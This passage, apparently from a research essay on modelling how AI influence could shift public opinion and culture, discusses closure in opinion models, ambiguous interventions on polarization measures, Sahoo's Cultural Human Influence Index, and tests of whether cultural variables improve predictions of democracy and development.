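| Initial rise in the average per unit of time, if everyone listens to the source | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| The same, if people ignore views 0.5 or more away | 0.036 | 0.003 |

If everyone listens, the current values of g and V are enough to predict their future values perfectly, but not to predict who would win a referendum. A government that needs a majority would be in opposite positions in Y and N.

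If people ignore distant views, as in the bounded confidence model, the pair isn't closed, meaning its current values don't determine how it changes. Most people in Y hold views close enough to the source's to be influenced by it, and most people in N don't, so the average rises twelve times as fast in Y. Starnini and colleagues describe how researchers extended a linear model from 1967 in this direction, by letting the strength of influence depend on both people's opinions. How the average changes then depends on the whole distribution of opinions, and adding a third or fourth summary number may not help.

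Networks can also break closure. Suppose 100 people stand in a ring, 50 saying yes and 50 saying no, and at each step one random person copies a random neighbour. If all the yeses stand together, the number of yeses has a 2% chance of changing at the next step, because only people at the two borders have a neighbour who disagrees. If yeses and noes alternate, the number is certain to change. The average opinion is the same in both rings, so it isn't enough to predict the chance of a change.

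In the theory of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present one, this kind of closure is called lumpability. *From Microscopic Heterogeneity to Macroscopic Complexity in the Contrarian Voter Model* (2015) points out that average opinion, the usual summary in models with two options, is a Markov chain only if lumpability holds. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) explains that simple totals usually fail because they ignore differences between individuals, and suggests refining the summary until closure holds. In a model of AI influence, this could mean keeping one average for people who use an assistant and another for people who don't.

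### Two ways to lower polarization

Modellers also want to know what would happen if a measure changed, but for some measures there is no single answer. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In their invented example, about 48% of the population has heart disease. If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to "medium", the risk is 10% with high HDL and low LDL, but 80% with low HDL and high LDL. The effect of setting it to medium could therefore be a large benefit or a large harm.

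Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial wouldn't expose the ambiguity, because it would produce one of the possible answers with no sign that a different diet or drug would have produced another.

Polarization has the same problem. The Esteban–Ray index (P) of population B falls from 0.25 to 0 whether everyone moves to the middle or to the position of a source at 1. If government policy follows average opinion, it stays at 0.5 in the first case and moves to 1 in the second. An equation that linked policy to P alone would give the same policy in both cases.

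The large American experiment with 25 treatments may be a real example, because some treatments that reduced dislike of the other party also lowered support for undemocratic practices, while others raised it. A team that tested only one of these treatments might have reported its result as the effect of reducing dislike.

Average opinion can be ambiguous too. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) notes that interventions on averages are not well defined, because different changes to individuals can change the average by the same amount. Suppose everyone's opinion is 0.45 and the average rises by 0.1. If everyone moves to 0.55, they all vote yes. If 20% of them move to 0.95 and the rest stay at 0.45, only that 20% vote yes.

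Spirtes and Scheines show, however, that a variable can have ambiguous effects on some outcomes and definite effects on others. If groups fight only over policy, conflict intensity is proportional to P in Esteban and Ray's formula, so to the extent that the formula is accurate, halving P halves the conflict no matter how it is done. The effect of halving P on whose policy wins remains ambiguous.

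Natural experiments on a source's influence face the same difficulty. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) studies causes that combine several components, such as GDP or years of education. It shows that a standard method for analysing natural experiments gives the right answer only if either the components all have the same effect, relative to their weight in the total, or the planned intervention changes them in the same proportions as the natural experiment did.

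For example, suppose an hour of asking an assistant about politics moves a user's opinion by one point, and an hour of coding with it has no effect. If some schools install the assistant and a tenth of the extra use is political, a researcher will estimate an effect of 0.1 points per hour. A campaign that persuaded people to spend an extra hour on political questions would have ten times that effect.

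*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) proposes that modellers state how they would carry out each intervention at the lower level, for instance by allowing only diets that affect the two kinds of cholesterol in comparable ways. In a model of culture, the modeller would describe an event that changes people's opinions, such as a broadcaster changing its position, and calculate its effect on P instead of changing P directly.

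### The Cultural Human Influence Index

An index can squeeze several kinds of information into one number by averaging them. Sahoo's Cultural Human Influence Index averages four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Production is one minus AI's share of the attention that people give to cultural works, after weighting each type of work by its importance to the community.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what reaches audiences that a person meaningfully oversees, giving more weight to channels with larger audiences.
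- Participation is the share of social time that people spend with one another instead of with AI.
- Diversity is the Shannon entropy of what AI systems produce divided by the entropy of what people produce, with a maximum of 1.

The index would register changes that opinion measures miss. Suppose people keep their opinions but switch to AI-written news and discuss politics with a companion app instead of their friends. Entropy, polarization and source distance stay the same, while production and participation fall. From this, a modeller could see that exposure to AI was growing before any AI system had changed anyone's mind.

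But the index includes neither the AI systems' positions nor people's responses to them. It also doesn't distinguish control by people in general from control by a few people. For example, a country whose only news source was a state broadcaster staffed entirely by humans could score 1 on production and selection.

The weights can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a country scores 0.2 on selection, 0.8 on production, and 0.9 on both participation and diversity. With equal weights its index is 0.7, the same as that of a country that scores 0.7 on everything, even though algorithms decide most of what people in the first country see. If a citizens' assembly there gave selection a weight of 0.55 and each of the other components a weight of 0.15, the index would be 0.5. Letting citizens choose the weights is reasonable, since the weights express what a community values. But countries with different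 weights can't compare their totals, which is awkward because Sahoo also wants an international body to monitor the index worldwide.

Sahoo partly solves this by requiring a review whenever any one score falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months. Sahoo argues that, with accurate measurement and enforcement, cultural harm then couldn't spread to politics and the economy undetected for more than 12 months, but I don't think this follows.

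If the limit were five points, a score could fall four points a year for a decade without triggering a review, and Kulveit and colleagues worry most about slow decline. The proposal does include a minimum for the diversity score, which would limit how far that score could slowly fall.

The diversity score has its own weakness, which Sahoo acknowledges. It can rise when culture becomes less diverse. If AI output has an entropy of 2 bits and human output has 4, the score is 0.5. If people then imitate AI and human output also drops to 2 bits, the score rises to 1. Sahoo would have citizens' assemblies adjust the minimum in such cases, but a modeller could simply record the two entropies separately.

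### Do cultural measures improve predictions?

Researchers can test whether a cultural measure is worth including in a model of political and economic change by fitting the model with and without it and comparing how well each version predicts held-out data.

*The Dynamics of Democracy, Development and Cultural Values* (Spaiser, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2014) compares many equations for the yearly change in democracy, using data from 65 countries from 1981 to 2006. It compares them using Bayes factors, which reward a good fit but penalise complexity. One equation used only a country's current democracy score and its Human Development Index, which combines education, income and life expectancy. It did about as well as the best equation that also included emancipative values, a survey measure of support for personal freedom and equality. The paper also found that these values rose fastest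 where development and democracy were already high.

An effect may not be small even if the evidence for it is weak. In the equation with emancipative values, raising them from 0.4 to 0.6 in a country with a development index of 0.8 would add about 0.005 a year to its democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1. Over 20 years, that would add about 0.1 if nothing else changed.

Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with data on 109 countries. Greater openness to outsiders and minorities predicted later democracy, and more secular values predicted later income and schooling, but not the other way round. The surveys began only around 1990, so to cover the whole twentieth century, they assumed that people keep the values of their youth and used each generation's answers to represent the decades when it grew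 up. They caution that time order doesn't prove causation. The results also changed when they replaced their measure of openness with narrower attitudes.

Both studies measured the level of certain values in each country. They didn't test diversity, polarization or alignment with a source, so a modeller can't use either study to choose among them.

A newer model would be a good starting point for such a test. In *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026) describe 148 countries from 1992 to 2022 with three numbers each, for democracy, economic inequality and GDP per person. From the yearly changes, they estimate a drift (the average change from a given starting point) and a diffusion (how widely actual changes vary around that average).

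The drift depends on income. Poor and middle-income countries drift towards moderate democracy and fairly high inequality, while rich countries drift towards either high or low democracy. Between those two levels, the drift is weak and changes are unusually variable, so countries that start out similar can end up far apart.

Bae and colleagues also checked for closure by subtracting the expected change from each actual change, scaling the difference by its usual variability, and testing whether one year's difference helped to predict the next year's. It hardly did, and they describe the model, which has no cultural variable, as having "approximate Markovian closure."

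Culture could still be important. A cultural influence that changed quickly could be part of what the model treats as random variation, and a slow one could be too weak to notice from year to year. Suppose culture gives each country a constant push, typically a tenth the size of the yearly random variation. The correlation between successive surprises would be only about 0.01. But the push would add up while the random changes partly cancelled out, so after 25 years its total effect would typically be half as large as theirs.

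The next step would be to add one cultural measure at a time as a fourth variable. Mehlhaff's estimates of polarization are an obvious candidate because they come from surveys rather than from the V-Dem experts who also supply the model's democracy scores.

Both versions of the model must use the same countries and years, since the version with culture might otherwise do better only because its countries have better data. The researcher should also hold back the final years, say 2013 to 2022, and predict them from earlier ones. Bae and colleagues instead held back randomly chosen changes from each country's history. That is adequate for fitting their model, but it allows training on a country's later years and testing on its earlier ones.

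Another problem is that years can pass between cultural surveys. If a researcher fills the gap between a 2010 survey and a 2015 survey by drawing a straight line, the figure for 2012 already contains information from 2015. Using only the most recent survey available for each year avoids this but gives a cruder measure.

The model gives a probability for every possible change, so a researcher can compare how probable each version made the changes that happened. Over 500 country-years, an average gain of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of that probability makes the whole set of outcomes about 150 times as probable. Years within a country are not independent, so the researcher should check that the gain doesn't come from a handful of countries. Shuffling the cultural measure between countries and refitting the model would show how large a gain could arise by chance.

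The choice of outcomes matters as much as the choice of cultural measures. Democracy scores and GDP per person could both hold steady during relative disempowerment, so the model should also predict labour's share of income and how closely government policy follows public opinion. Researchers would first have to build the data for alignment with a dominant source, because there is no series on sources' positions and responsiveness that is comparable across many countries. A measure that predicted little from 1992 to 2022 could still matter once AI systems have large audiences, because that period ends just as chatbots were arriving.
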